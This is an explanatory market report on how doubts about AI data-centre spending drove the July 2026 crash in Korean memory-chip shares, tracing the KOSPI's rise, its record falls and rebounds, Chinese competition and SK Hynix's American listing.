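# How the July 2026 AI chip sell-off spread to Seoul and emerging markets

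## The Korean market before the fall

In July 2026, investors sold off shares in companies that supply AI data centres because they doubted that spending on AI, and with it demand for chips, would keep growing fast enough to justify share prices. American technology shares fell, and South Korean shares fell much further. The KOSPI, South Korea's main stock index, lost about 22% in the month. The index weights companies by market value, and two memory chip makers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, account for more than half of it.

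Before the losses, the KOSPI had risen almost fourfold in eighteen months, from 2,399 at the end of 2024 to a record close of 9,114.55 on 22 June 2026. By then it had also had several highly volatile days, including the worst in its history.

### Memory chips and the shortage

Samsung and SK Hynix make two main kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on and loses it when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps data without power and is used in solid-state drives. Samsung also sells phones, televisions and refrigerators, but its chip division earned 53.7 trillion of the 57.2 trillion won in operating profit that Samsung (2026) reported for the first quarter of 2026.

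An AI model is a very large set of numbers that a processor has to read from memory repeatedly to produce an answer. If the memory is slow, an expensive processor sits idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips mounted beside the processor, reduces that waiting, and AI servers need large amounts of it. SK Hynix is the main memory supplier to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix posts fivefold profit surge in Q1, beats estimates*. Samsung began mass sales of HBM4, its newest generation of HBM, for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform early in 2026. Hyperscalers, companies such as Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon that build very large data centres, buy most AI chips.

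Demand extended well beyond HBM. In its results for the quarter, SK Hynix (2026) argued that AI was moving from training large models to "agentic" systems, which run a model repeatedly to carry out a task, and that this shift raised demand for both DRAM and NAND. Cloud companies were also buying more general-purpose servers, which use ordinary DRAM, to run AI services.

Supply could not keep up, partly because DRAM makers were moving capacity to HBM and servers, which left less for personal computers and phones, according to *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) by the market researcher TrendForce. The makers' inventories were very low, TrendForce found, and when cloud companies accepted higher prices, other customers followed to secure supply. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by 93 to 98% in the first quarter of 2026, and the industry's revenue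 rose by 81% to $97 billion, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026). TrendForce expected contract prices to rise another 58 to 63% in the second quarter.

A price rise of this kind goes almost entirely into profit, because a chip costs about as much to make as it did before. From the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, SK Hynix's revenue grew by 19.7 trillion won and its operating profit by 18.4 trillion, or about 93% of the extra revenue. Its operating margin reached 72%, compared with 58% in the same quarter for TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker that the industry treats as its benchmark for profitability (The Korea Times, 2026).

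At the end of 2025, an analyst at Yuanta Securities expected Samsung and SK Hynix to make more than 100 trillion won in combined operating profit in 2026. They made 94.8 trillion won in the first three months. Rising profit forecasts would have lifted both share prices even if investors had paid no more than before for each won of expected earnings.

Rajat Agarwal, a strategist at Société Générale, describes a loop in which tight supply and rising prices for memory chips led analysts to raise their profit forecasts, and the higher forecasts led investors to accept higher valuations. Korean shares had traded for fifteen years at about the book value of the companies' assets. Agarwal (2026) calculates in *Plunge in South Korean stocks saps an astounding market ride for now* that they had reached more than twice book value by the peak of February 2026. Yet the reported earnings per share of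 the larger Korean companies had barely passed their highs of 2018 and 2021, so until then investors were paying mostly for profits they expected. The first-quarter results included a good part of those profits, but memory has always been a cyclical business, and one spectacular quarter is weak evidence of how long a shortage will last.

### The climb from 2,399 to 9,114

South Korea was in a political crisis at the end of 2024, after President Yoon Suk Yeol tried to impose martial law and parliament impeached him. Lee Jae Myung won the snap election that followed and took office on 4 June 2025 with a stock market plan called "Kospi 5000". On 20 June the Kospi index closed above 3,000 for the first time in nearly three and a half years. The chip shortage does not explain this early stage of the rally.

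Lee targeted the "Korea discount", the low price of Korean shares relative to the companies' assets and to shares elsewhere. Investors blamed it on the chaebol, the family-run conglomerates that dominate the economy, and on the weak rights of their minority shareholders. His government changed the commercial code so that directors owe an explicit duty to shareholders. It also pressed for clearer disclosure and offered tax incentives to individuals who bought domestic shares. In addition, it moved to make companies cancel treasury shares, which they have bought back from investors. Cancelling these shares gives each remaining share a larger stake in the business, but Korean managements had often kept them to protect their own control.

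These measures apply to banks and shipbuilders as much as to chipmakers, and they best explain the gains outside the chip industry. In The Korea Times' *KOSPI tops another historic milestone 9,000 on chip rally* (2026), Daishin Securities analyst Lee Kyoung-min attributed the gains in chip shares to long-term memory contracts and the gains in other shares to reform.

By the autumn of 2025, chip stocks dominated the Korean market. The KOSPI closed above 4,000 for the first time on 27 October and ended the year at 4,214.17, up 75.62% for the year. The Korea Times' *Korean stock market finishes 2025 on high note* (2025) ranks that as the third-largest annual rise in the index's history, after 1987 and 1999. Samsung's shares rose 125% over the year and SK Hynix's about 250%, according to AJP's *Stock boom, currency bust* (2025). Analysts at the big brokerages expected the index to trade between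 3,500 and 5,500 in 2026. It reached 5,000 on 22 January and 6,000 on 25 February. By then the Korean market was worth more than Germany's or France's.

Buying by Korean households sustained the rise. Foreign funds had bought early, after the election, but sold steadily from November 2025. Net foreign selling (sales minus purchases) reached nearly $15 billion in 2026 by early March. Korean individuals bought as foreigners sold, most heavily when prices dropped sharply. This pattern continued into the summer. *Kospi surges 7% to reclaim 8,000 after 'Black Monday' rout* (Song, 2026) reports 22 consecutive sessions of net foreign selling up to 9 June, worth more than 81 trillion won, or about $52 billion.

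Every purchase is also a sale, so figures of this kind are not proof of who pushed prices up. Still, the KOSPI passed 8,000 on 26 May during that foreign selling only because domestic buyers were willing to pay more than the sellers had paid.

Individual investors put some of their money into exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds that trade on an exchange like shares. A riskier type, the single-stock leveraged ETF, aims to return a multiple, usually twice, of one share's daily gain or loss. Funds of this type on Samsung and SK Hynix brought more money into the two shares. Individuals can also buy shares with a margin loan, which a broker lends them and secures on those shares. If the shares' value no longer covers the loan, the broker may sell them without the client's agreement, which is called a forced sale.

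The gain cannot be divided cleanly among profits, reform and household buying, because each fed the others. Better profits drew in savers, whom the government was also encouraging to invest. The rally seems to have become narrow by 22 June, the day of the record close. SBS Star's *Kospi Hits Another Record High to Close at 9,114 Amid Iran Negotiations* (2026) reported that the KOSPI rose 0.69% that day to 9,114.55, while 742 of its shares fell and only 148 rose. SK Hynix gained 5.61%, helped by reports that American regulators had nearly finished reviewing its plan for American depositary receipts (ADRs), which trade in the United States and represent shares of a foreign company. Individuals bought a net 2.1 trillion won of shares, and foreigners sold a net 2.5 trillion.

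The KOSPI's peak during trading was higher than its record close. *Black Thursday* (Lee Yeon-woo, 2026) measures later losses from that intraday peak, 9,385 on 19 June, so its figures are larger than losses measured from the record close.

### The record fall of 4 March 2026

The first serious break in the rally came when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and was unrelated to chips. The KOSPI fell by 7.2% on 3 March and by another 698.37 points, or 12.06%, on 4 March, closing at 5,093.54. Financial News' *Worst stock market since 9/11* (2026), which draws on Korea Exchange data, identifies the 4 March drop as the largest one-day fall in the index's history in both points and percentage terms. The previous percentage record was 12.02%, set on 12 September 2001, right after the attacks on the United States.

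Later headlines used the word "record" loosely, without always separating points from percentages. The same percentage loss is worth more points when an index is higher. One percent of the KOSPI was about 58 points before the fall of 4 March and 91 points on 22 June. The fall of 23 June 2026 was the largest ever in points but only the fifth-largest in percentage terms. The index lost 10.84%, or 732.09 points, on 28 July, according to Financial News' *KOSPI Falls Below 6,000 Intraday as Foreign Investors Dump 4 Trillion Won* (2026), but this broke neither record.

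The Korea Exchange used two safety mechanisms on 4 March and repeatedly afterwards. The first, a circuit breaker, halts all share trading after the index falls by a set percentage. Under the exchange's *Circuit Breakers in stock market*, a fall of more than 8% from the previous close that lasts for one minute stops trading for 20 minutes. A second halt of the same length can follow at 15%, and at 20% the market closes for the day. The second mechanism, the sidecar, is milder and comes earlier. According to Edaily, when futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of large companies, move by more than 5% for one minute, the exchange suspends computer-driven programme orders in that direction for five minutes.

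War triggered the fall, but the way investors had bought the rally seems to have made it worse. Lee Sang-heon, an analyst at iM Securities, pointed to large sell orders from ETFs that held the biggest companies and had attracted a lot of retail money. On 5 March the KOSPI rose 9.63%, to about 5,584. Bloomingbit's *KOSPI surges 9.6% to the 5,580 level* attributes the recovery mainly to individual buyers. On 9 March a jump in oil prices set off another circuit breaker. The main market lost nearly 1,000 trillion won of value in March, its largest monthly loss up to then, according to Financial News (2026).

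Agarwal expected the market to need time to form a durable base, but it needed very little. Investors turned back to AI after a ceasefire in April, and the KOSPI rose by more than 60% from early April to the first week of June. People who had bought during the March panic made a great deal of money, which very likely encouraged them to buy during the next one.

### Three falls in June

The June falls came from the chip trade. On each of the three days, the index fell more than 8% during trading and triggered a circuit breaker, although on 26 June it recovered part of the loss before the close.

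| Date (2026) | Close | Fall in points | Fall in % | Rank at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 5,093.54 | 698.37 | 12.06 | Largest in points and in % |
| 8 June | 7,484.41 | 676.18 | 8.29 | Second in points, ninth in % |
| 23 June | 8,203.84 | 910.71 | 9.99 | Largest in points, fifth in % |
| 26 June | 8,411.21 | 519.09 | 5.81 | Below the 8 June fall on both counts |

The KOSPI lost 5.54% on Friday 5 June after disappointing news from Broadcom, an American chip company. That night the US government reported 172,000 new jobs for May, twice what economists had expected. Investors concluded that the Federal Reserve might raise interest rates, and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies listed in the United States, dropped 10.3%. The Seoul market reacted when it opened on Monday 8 June, and the circuit breaker halted trading at 9:03 a.m. Jun (2026), in *KOSPI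 plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle*, also cites fear that chip profits had peaked and a won at its weakest against the dollar in 17 years.

Japan's and Taiwan's main indices fell by less than 4% that day. Lee Young-won of Heungkuk Securities attributed the difference to the price of Korean chip shares rather than to interest rates or any company's results. *'Black Monday' Triggered by Semiconductors… 600 Trillion Won in Market Cap Vanished* (Kim Kyung-eun, 2026) gives some support to this view. It reports that Korea's semiconductor index had risen by 176% from the start of the year to its June peak, compared with 91.5% for the Philadelphia index.

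The next day the KOSPI rose 8.18% to 8,096.93, back within 1% of Friday's close, and SK Hynix rose nearly 16%. American chip shares had recovered overnight, and Business Recorder's *South Korean shares rebound more than 8% as chipmakers jump* (2026) also mentions strong Korean economic growth figures. Foreign investors sold another 2 trillion won of shares as the market recovered.

The fall of 23 June is harder to explain. It came one day after the record close, and Samsung and SK Hynix each lost more than 12%. *KOSPI plunges 9.9% on foreign and institutional selling* (Bae and Lim, 2026) reports weak American technology shares and renewed doubts about the returns on AI investment, while AI companies were raising large amounts of capital. It also mentions disappointment that MSCI, the index company, had left South Korea off the watchlist for its developed-market index. South Korea therefore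 remained in the MSCI Emerging Markets Index with Taiwan, China and India. Most emerging-market funds follow this index or measure themselves against it.

None of this looks large enough to explain a 10% fall. The Nasdaq, the technology-heavy American index, had lost only 1.3% the day before, and Goldman and Towfighi, in *Wall Street is getting trampled by an AI sell-off*, found no obvious catalyst. Han Ji-young of Kiwoom Securities noted that oil, the dollar and American bond yields had barely moved, and concluded that investors were taking profits in shares that had attracted too much money. This is probably the best account available, but it doesn't explain why they all sold on a Tuesday in late June. Individuals bought a net 11.11 trillion won of shares, a daily record, according to combined figures from the Korea Exchange and Nextrade, a smaller rival trading venue, reported in *Foreign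 sell-off in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%* (Jun, 2026). The index regained 8.9% over the next two sessions.

On 26 June investors had a more specific worry, the chip shortage itself. Micron, the American memory maker, had said that chips would remain scarce for a long time, and investors at first took this as good news for Samsung and SK Hynix. Then Apple raised the prices of Macs and iPads because memory was so expensive. Financial News' *KOSPI Plunges 5.8% on Fears of Slowing Semiconductor Demand from Apple* (2026) describes how, within a day, investors came to see the same scarcity as a threat to demand. If Apple could not absorb the cost, hyperscalers might not be able to either, and they might build less. Park's *KOSPI Plummets Over 5%, Falls Below 8,400 Mark* adds a report that OpenAI might delay its stock-market listing because investors balked at a valuation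 of about $1 trillion.

The KOSPI fell as much as 9% that day and closed down 5.81%. The fall triggered the market's fifth circuit breaker of 2026, compared with six in all previous years combined. Individual investors bought about 8.2 trillion won of shares, while foreign investors and institutions sold.

It is less clear whether the fear about demand was justified. TrendForce forecast that server DRAM prices would rise by 13 to 18% in the third quarter, far more slowly than DRAM prices had risen in the spring. It attributed part of the slowdown to long-term contracts that limited price increases for American cloud companies. Those companies had also built up stocks of DRAM in the second quarter because a shortage of central processors was delaying server assembly. The market as a whole remained undersupplied, and TrendForce already expected a shortage of server DRAM in 2027.

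## July 2026 day by day, and the news behind each fall

The KOSPI began July about 7% below its June record and lost another 22% by the end of the month. The table lists the main sessions, with share prices in won. The fifth column covers the last American session before Seoul opened, where "chip index" means the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index.

| Date | KOSPI close | Samsung | SK Hynix | Last US session | Reported trigger |
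|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | 7,648.09 (−7.89%) | 286,000 (−9.06%) | 2,187,000 (−14.57%) | – | Meta's plan to sell spare computing capacity; Apple's talks with Chinese memory makers |
| 13 July | 6,806.93 (−8.95%) | 254,500 (−10.70%) | 1,845,000 (−15.37%) | SK Hynix ADRs +12.8% on their first day | Profit-taking after the ADR listing; a warning about SK Hynix's earnings |
| 16 July | 6,820.60 (−6.37%) | 255,000 (−8.77%) | 1,842,000 (−11.53%) | SK Hynix ADRs −9% | Data-centre delays; share offering by the Chinese memory maker CXMT |
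| 20 July | 6,516.27 (−4.46%) | 244,000 (−4.31%) | 1,764,000 (−4.23%) | Nasdaq −1.40%, chip index −1.63% | Doubts about returns on AI spending; a low-cost Chinese AI model; oil supply |
| 28 July | 6,023.66 (−10.84%) | 220,000 (−13.39%) | 1,550,000 (−14.65%) | Nasdaq −0.2%, chip index −2.23% | CXMT's first day of trading; progress in Chinese chipmaking tools; AI companies' finances |
| 29 July | 5,663.24 (−5.98%) | 208,500 (−5.23%) | 1,401,000 (−9.61%) | Chip index −4.49% | SK Hynix's results, below forecasts |
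| 31 July | 6,595.45 (+17.91%) | 262,500 (+26.81%) | 1,718,000 (+29.95%) | Chip index about +8% | Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud results |

### The course of the month

After the fall of 2 July, Han Ji-young of Kiwoom Securities named four events that could still improve market sentiment: Samsung's preliminary earnings on 7 July, SK Hynix's American listing on 10 July, SK Hynix's earnings on 29 July, and results from the largest American technology companies late in the month (Lee Yeon-woo, 2026, *KOSPI sinks below 8,000 on fears over slowing AI chip demand*).

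The first three events did not lift the KOSPI. The index fell by 395 points, or 4.9%, on 7 July, according to Kim Yu-hyang's *KOSPI plunges 4.9% to the 7,600s* (2026). It fell 8.95% on 13 July, the first Seoul session after the listing, and 5.98% on the day of SK Hynix's results. Only the American results lifted it, on the last trading day of July.

Most of the month's net loss had already happened by 13 July, when the index closed nearly 20% below its level at the end of June. After more falls and rebounds, it stood at 6,755.75 on 27 July, barely lower than on 13 July. It then lost 17% in three sessions and gained 18% in one, so the last week drew the headlines but accounted for only about two percentage points of July's final loss. An explanation that covers only 28 July therefore leaves out most of the loss, which came when the news was mostly about Meta, Apple and SK Hynix itself.

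Foreign investors sold a net 5.46 trillion won of shares on 2 July, their tenth straight day of net selling. They sold a net 1.44 trillion won on 16 July, 4.98 trillion on 28 July and 1.22 trillion on 29 July. Korean individuals bought a net 5.39 trillion won on 2 July, 2.78 trillion on 16 July and 4.32 trillion on 28 July.

The amount foreigners sold each day doesn't match the size of the fall very well. On 29 July they sold about a quarter as much as the day before, yet the index fell as much as 12.6% before recovering about half of that. Hunter, Wee and Lee, in *South Korea $2 trillion stock rout breaks records*, describe light trading that day and suggest that buyers had disappeared. When there are few buyers, modest selling can move prices a long way, so foreign selling is a poor measure of how much bad news arrived on a given day.

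### Doubts about spending on AI

Investors value a memory maker by the profits they expect it to earn over several years, and in 2026 those profits depended on a shortage. If hyperscalers order slightly less memory than the makers can supply, buyers stop bidding against each other and prices can fall quickly. At SK Hynix's first-quarter operating margin of 72%, a 10% price cut on the same number of chips would reduce operating profit by about 14%, and a 36% cut would halve it. A cut that large seemed plausible after a quarter in which contract prices for conventional DRAM had nearly doubled.

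On 2 July investors worried about reports that Meta might start a cloud business to rent out surplus computing capacity. If Meta had already bought more servers than it could use, it might order less memory. Companies that rented from Meta would also have less need for other cloud companies to build capacity for them.

A more favorable reading is that a company that can rent out its spare servers earns money on them and has less reason to stop building. The analysts Lee Yeon-woo cites treated the news as noise. They compared it with earlier scares over DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap AI model hit chip shares early in 2025, and TurboQuant, a compression technique meant to reduce the memory AI models need. They saw no evidence that demand or earnings had slowed, but SK Hynix still fell 14.57% in a day.

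Two weeks later the concern was whether companies could build the data centres they had planned. Morgan Stanley said cancellations and delays were becoming more widespread, according to Lee Yeon-woo's *KOSPI tumbles back below 7,000 in 'Black Thursday' rout* (2026). The bank cited a postponed project in Wyoming and a one-year moratorium on new data-centre construction in New York. A data centre that opens a year late needs its servers and their memory chips a year later. During a shortage another customer would probably take the chips, so a few delays do little harm, but many at once would end the shortage. Two examples don't show how common delays were, and the New York moratorium is a political obstacle rather than a sign of weaker demand.

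The Bank of Korea also raised interest rates on 16 July, but investors had largely expected the increase, and Lee Yeon-woo reports that it had little effect on shares.

By 20 July, investors were less concerned about whether demand for AI would last than about whether data centres would produce enough sales and profit, according to Financial News' *'Sell-side circuit breaker' sends KOSPI down 4.46% to 6,516* (2026). The next question was whether the hyperscalers could keep paying. On 28 July, Financial News reported that the prices of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's failure to repay, had risen together for Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. Jo A-in of Samsung Securities took this as a sign that worries about cash flow were spreading to the credit market.

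A memory maker's customers had paid for much of their expansion out of their own earnings, so their cash flow affects its sales. If Alphabet, for example, spends more on data centres than its business brings in after running costs, its free cash flow turns negative. It then has to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building, and nervous lenders can slow it down. That would reduce memory orders even if demand for AI had not fallen. The swap prices are only mild evidence that this was about to happen, because insurance on a very safe borrower can become noticeably more expensive while default remains very unlikely.

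Jo also mentioned renewed debate about "circular trading". Nvidia had announced large AI investments with SK Group, OpenAI and others, and some of its partners buy its chips. When a supplier helps finance its customers, part of the demand for its products depends on its own profits, so demand and profits could shrink together.

Shipments in July gave little support to any of these fears. Korea's semiconductor exports in the first ten days of the month were $11.2 billion, 193% higher than a year earlier, according to Lee Yeon-woo's *KOSPI tumbles below 7,000 in 'Black Monday' sell-off* (2026). Kim Seok-hwan of Mirae Asset Securities conceded that higher memory prices explained some of the increase, but found limited evidence of a sharp contraction in demand. However, these exports filled orders placed earlier, and investors were worried about 2027 and after.

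### Competition from China

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the memory market, and a shortage lasts longer when few companies can add supply. Four pieces of Chinese news in July suggested their advantage might shrink.

The earliest news behind the falls was a report on 2 July that Apple, which had just raised its own prices, was in supply talks with two Chinese memory makers. A customer that large can refuse a price rise more easily if it has another possible supplier, even if it never buys much from it.

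When the KOSPI fell on 16 July, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, was taking orders for an $8.55 billion share offering. The money could pay for new factories, whose output would lower DRAM prices for every producer. A memory plant takes years to build and fill, so the offering was unlikely to lower prices in 2026. But share prices also reflect profits expected in later years, which the added supply could reduce.

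On Monday 27 July, CXMT's shares rose 466% on their first day of trading in Shanghai, according to ABC News' *South Korea's Kospi index sinks more than 9% on heavy selling* (2026). By the end of the day the company was worth more than Intel, according to Seong Jin-woo's *KOSPI crashes on bad news from the US and China* (2026). The jump brought CXMT no money, because it had sold its shares at the offering price. But it showed that Chinese investors would pay a lot for a memory maker, which would let CXMT raise more money cheaply later.

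Two other explanations of CXMT's effect are weaker. KB Kookmin Bank suggested that the listing drew money away from Korea. Han Ji-young replied in Seong's report that foreigners could not yet trade CXMT freely through the link between the Hong Kong and Shanghai exchanges, so few could have sold Samsung to buy it. Han expected a mainly psychological effect, which seems right. The second explanation, that the debut alone caused Tuesday's 10.84% fall, fits the timing poorly. Shanghai and Seoul trade during mostly the same hours, so investors in Seoul could watch CXMT soar on Monday and had several hours to react that day.

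By Tuesday morning, there were new reports that Chinese equipment makers might be able to mass-produce deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Shares in ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market for lithography machines, fell sharply. The United States and its allies restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, which limits how fast companies such as CXMT can expand and improve, and Chinese-made machines would weaken that limit. CNA's *Seoul, Tokyo lead Asian plunge as tech stocks suffer fresh rout* (2026) also lists a reported Chinese breakthrough among the causes of the day's fall. Jo thought the machines were unlikely to threaten the global industry in the short term, but that the speed of the progress had unsettled investors. Jo's employer belongs to the same group as Samsung Electronics, but the view is reasonable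 because equipping a factory that can compete on cost is much harder than making a machine that works.

The fourth item was the release of Kimi K3, a low-cost AI model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which Financial News listed among the reasons for the fall of 20 July. A cheap model could hurt memory makers in two ways. If it needs less computing for each answer, the same work requires fewer servers. And if it forces American AI companies to lower their prices, they have less revenue to spend on data centres.

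Financial News adds the usual counterargument, that cheaper AI attracts more use and could raise total demand for memory. The outcome depends on how much use grows. If each answer needs half as much memory, total demand rises only if people ask for more than twice as many answers. Kimi K3 had not been out long enough for anyone to know whether they would.

Share prices elsewhere suggest that investors were marking down memory stocks in general, not just Korean ones. Kioxia, a Japanese memory maker, fell more than 13% on 16 July and 13.9% on 29 July, when SK Hynix closed 9.61% lower. Micron lost 8.85% in New York on the night between the two big falls in Seoul, according to Seol Rae-on's *Please save me, I'll never buy stocks again* (2026). On 29 July, TSMC, which makes processors and competes less with CXMT, lost only 3.5%, while UMC, a Taiwanese maker of older kinds of chip that faces Chinese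 rivals, lost 9.7%.

This evidence is ambiguous, because some of Kioxia's fall probably came from traders closing earlier bets. Jon Withaar of Pictet Asset Management saw panic and forced selling across Asian technology shares on 29 July, and noticed that unpopular Japanese shares such as Nintendo and Sony, neither of which makes memory chips, were rising strongly. Their rise suggests that traders who had bet on chipmakers and against these companies were closing both bets at once.

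### Why a sixfold rise in profit disappointed

SK Hynix reported the best results in its history on 29 July, with profit up sixfold, but its shares fell by nearly 20% during the session and closed 9.61% lower. Investors had already priced in a very large increase, so the share price depended on how profit compared with the forecast, and profit came in below it.

When results fall slightly short of forecasts, the share price can fall much further, because investors may lower both their profit forecasts and the multiple of profit they will pay. Suppose they pay eight times a company's expected annual profit. If a disappointing quarter leads analysts to cut their profit forecast by 5%, the price should fall by 5%. If investors also become less confident about later years and will pay only seven times profit, the price falls by 17% in total. These figures are invented, but they show how the loop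 of forecasts and valuations that Agarwal described works in reverse.

Investors also treat a memory maker's earnings miss as a clue to the stage of the cycle. They expect profits to rise until supply catches up with demand and then to drop steeply, as in past cycles, so SK Hynix's profit could be close to its peak even at six times its earlier level. They can't know in advance when the turn will come, so they look for signs such as slightly slower growth than analysts forecast.

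Investors had some warning of the miss. Korea Investment & Securities said on 13 July that second-quarter earnings might fall short, which Lee Yeon-woo gives as one reason for the 15.37% drop in SK Hynix's shares that day. By the evening of 28 July the shares had lost another 16%, and investors had had two weeks to price in a weaker quarter. Han Ji-young instead attributes the selling on 29 July to panic among investors who had expected a rebound after the previous day's 10.84% fall and didn't get one.

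Low valuations did little to protect Korean shares. KB Kookmin Bank noted on 28 July that they were cheaper relative to earnings than at the lowest point of the 2008 financial crisis, and called this attractive for long-term investors. But prices can also be low relative to current earnings because investors expect those earnings to fall. Memory makers often look cheapest near the top of the cycle, when profits are highest and investors have begun to doubt that they will last.

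### The rebound, the month and the record books

Some reports from the end of July condense events so much that the timing is unclear, and others appeared before the month ended. Three of their claims can be checked against the index's closing figures.

On Thursday 30 July, the KOSPI rose more than 5% early in the day after an upbeat conference call by Samsung, but it lost that gain and closed at about 5,594. On Friday it rebounded by about 1,002 points, or 17.91%, to close at 6,595.45. This was a record gain in both points and percentage terms, as Lee Yeon-woo reported in *KOSPI rockets 18% in record-breaking rally* (2026). The index had risen by more than 10% in a day only once before, on 30 October 2008.

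Lee Yeon-woo also writes that the rally erased the losses of the previous three sessions, which is true only of Samsung. Samsung closed at 254,000 won on 27 July and finished the week at 262,500. SK Hynix fell from about 1,816,000 won to 1,718,000 over the same period, although it briefly rose by the 30% daily limit during the rally. The index had fallen 17.2% over the three sessions and would have needed a 20.8% gain to recover. It ended 2.4% below its 27 July close.

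Foreign investors bought a net 7.22 trillion won of shares that Friday, more than half of what they had sold on 2, 16, 28 and 29 July combined. Institutions bought 1.18 trillion, while individuals sold 8.25 trillion, a record according to *Crushed by Kospi rout, angry Koreans rip Lee* (Lee and Cha, 2026).

The main news was that Microsoft and Amazon had reported better cloud results than investors expected, which suggested that spending on data centres was beginning to bring in revenue. Microsoft's market value jumped by $450 billion, according to a headline in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026). Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, had also disclosed his first purchase of SK Hynix shares, worth about 4.9 billion won. That may have encouraged other investors, but foreigners bought almost 1,500 times as much.

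The cloud results were fairly direct evidence against the doubts about AI spending. They had no bearing on CXMT, Chinese lithography or Kimi K3, but SK Hynix still rose almost 30%. Doubts about spending may have caused more of the earlier fall than competition did. Alternatively, the falls of the last week may have gone so far beyond what the news justified that any good news would have set off a large rebound. Mixo Das, a strategist at JPMorgan, leaned towards the second explanation, saying that Korean valuations were low and that leveraged ETFs had effectively finished selling. The size of the rise supports his view, because cloud revenue at two American companies can't have raised a Korean memory maker's long-run profits by 30% overnight.

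The KOSPI fell 22.2% in July, its steepest monthly loss since October 2008, according to Korea Exchange data in IANS's *7 in 10 S. Korean stocks fall in July* (2026). Samsung's shares fell 21% and SK Hynix's 35%. The Kosdaq, Korea's second market, lists smaller companies and neither of those two, but it fell 21.4%, also its worst month since October 2008.

Larger figures come from reports written before the final close. The index was down 34% for the month on the evening of 30 July, the figure in Park Kyung-bo's *Has the KOSPI hit bottom after losing 34% in July?* (2026). Hunter and colleagues wrote on 29 July that the market was on course for its steepest monthly decline on record, which remained true until Friday 31 July.

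The KOSPI's fall on 28 July ranks second in points, after 23 June, and fourth in percentage terms, after 4 March 2026, 12 September 2001 and 17 April 2000, when the index lost 11.63%. Seong correctly finds it worse than the 9.44% fall on 16 October 2008. The 16 October fall was not the largest of the 2008 crisis, since the KOSPI lost 10.57% on 24 October, according to the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun.

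## How falls passed between New York and Seoul

Shares trade in Seoul from 9:00 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. New York's summer session runs from 10:30 p.m. to 5:00 a.m. Seoul time, so the two markets are never open together. Investors who place orders for the Seoul opening already know how American chip shares closed four hours earlier, so the first prices of the day reflect the night's American news. American investors have seven hours between Seoul's close and their own opening.

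The opening price shows roughly how much of a day's fall came from overnight news. On 28 July the KOSPI opened at 6,400.27, or 5.26% below Monday's close, according to Money Today's *SK Hynix Begins Conversion Between Domestic Shares and ADRs* (2026). It then lost another 5.9% by the close, so about half of the day's fall happened while New York was shut. Even the drop at the opening was more than twice the 2.23% that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost in the preceding American session. The overnight part mattered more on 8 June, when Seoul's circuit breaker halted trading three minutes after the opening.

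### Shared customers and shared owners

Hyperscalers' spending plans help investors forecast orders for Korean chips. Roytburg (2026) reports in *'A lot of panic around the AI investment'* that Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to as much as $205 billion, from $91 billion in 2025. The rating agency Moody's expected the six largest hyperscalers to spend about $785 billion in 2026 and close to $1 trillion in 2027. An investor who doubts the 2027 forecast has a reason to sell both Micron in New York and SK Hynix in Seoul, whether or not either share has moved yet.

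This link doesn't make all AI shares fall together. Alphabet's heavy spending costs its shareholders money but earns money for memory makers, and for months investors had been buying chipmakers and selling hyperscalers. Ohsung Kwon of Wells Fargo calculated that the correlation between the two groups fell to −31% in July, the lowest on record. Kwon argued that both groups should fall at once if investors really expected hyperscalers to cut their budgets. Google and Meta had also signed five-year agreements that fixed prices and volumes, so a smaller budget would not immediately reduce those orders.

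A fall in Nvidia's shares can spread to SK Hynix through investors who own both, even when nothing has changed at SK Hynix. Suppose a fund aims for yearly price swings of 10% and holds shares that swing by 20%, so it keeps half its money in shares. If Nvidia's losses push the swings up to 25%, the fund can keep only 40% in shares and has to sell a fifth of its holding, which may include Korean shares.

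Funds of this kind, called volatility-control funds, had to sell on the big down days in late June, according to Advisor Perspectives. Goldman Sachs traders warned that there were few buy and sell orders near the current price. This fits the shared-owner explanation, but it doesn't show that any particular fund sold SK Hynix because it had lost money on Nvidia. The selling was quite narrow. On 23 June, the S&P 500 fell although more of its shares rose than fell, and on 16 July nearly three-quarters of them rose. Funds that needed to cut risk everywhere would probably have sold more widely. Either bad news about chips or selling by funds with too much money in chip shares would have produced roughly this pattern.

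Korean households also owned shares in both markets. In the month to late July, the foreign security they bought most was an American ETF that aims for three times the daily return of the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, according to Lee Yeon-woo's *Koreans can buy SK hynix shares at home* (2026). SK Hynix's new American security ranked second, with net purchases of $675.5 million.

### SK Hynix lists in New York

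Before July, most Americans found it hard to buy SK Hynix shares. They had to trade in Seoul in the middle of the night or buy thinly traded ADRs that the company had not sponsored, as Fortune (2026) explained shortly before the company listed on Nasdaq. The listing would let them trade SK Hynix and Micron in the same brokerage account.

The Seoul share price determined how much SK Hynix could raise. The company planned to issue up to 17.79 million new shares, about 2.5% of its total, and sell them in America as ADRs. It had hoped to raise 45.45 trillion won, but lowered the figure to 43.14 trillion on 6 July because its shares had fallen from 2.55 million won on 23 June to 2.42 million, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix lowers Nasdaq ADR offering to $28 bil* (2026). By 9 July the shares had fallen to 2.186 million won.

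That day SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion by selling 177.9 million ADRs, each representing a tenth of a Seoul share, at $149 each. The price was about 3% above the Seoul close, according to Renaissance Capital's *SK hynix prices US IPO at $149* (2026). Baillie Gifford, Coatue and Situational Awareness Partners had indicated interest in buying up to $7 billion between them, according to SK Hynix's *Prospectus* (2026). Fortune (2026) ranks the sale as the largest American listing by a foreign company and the second-largest share sale in American history, after SpaceX's in June.

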